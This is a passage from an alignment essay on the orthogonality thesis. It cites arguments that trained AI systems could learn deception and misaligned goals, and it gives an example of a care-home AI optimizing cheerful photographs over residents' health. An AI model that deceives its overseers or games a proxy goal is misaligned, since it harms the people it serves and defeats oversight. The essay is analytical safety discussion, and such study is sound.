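Other arguments need much less. One harmful goal compatible with high intelligence is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Armstrong sees this warning as the thesis's main practical relevance for AI designers. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that systems trained like today's most capable ones could learn to act deceptively and acquire misaligned goals. Their argument requires only concepts that a model can learn from human writing. *No Strong Orthogonality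 From Selection Pressure* likewise accepts that a crude optimizer with access to laboratories, computer networks and money could do enormous damage without reflecting on its goals.

*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* calls it encouraging that selection narrows the range of goals an agent can have. But a narrower range is safer only if it leaves out the harmful goals. Suppose there are a million possible goals, 999,000 of them harmful, and training can produce only 1,000. Those 1,000 might include 10 harmful goals or 990, and we can't tell which from the size of the range.

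The limit could make things worse. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, although this isn't his leading hypothesis. The stable goals might be limited to direct functions of sense data, because only those can be supervised adequately when the system retrains itself. Intelligence and goals would then be far from independent. A system running a care home might stop optimizing for the residents' health but continue to optimize for cheerful photographs.
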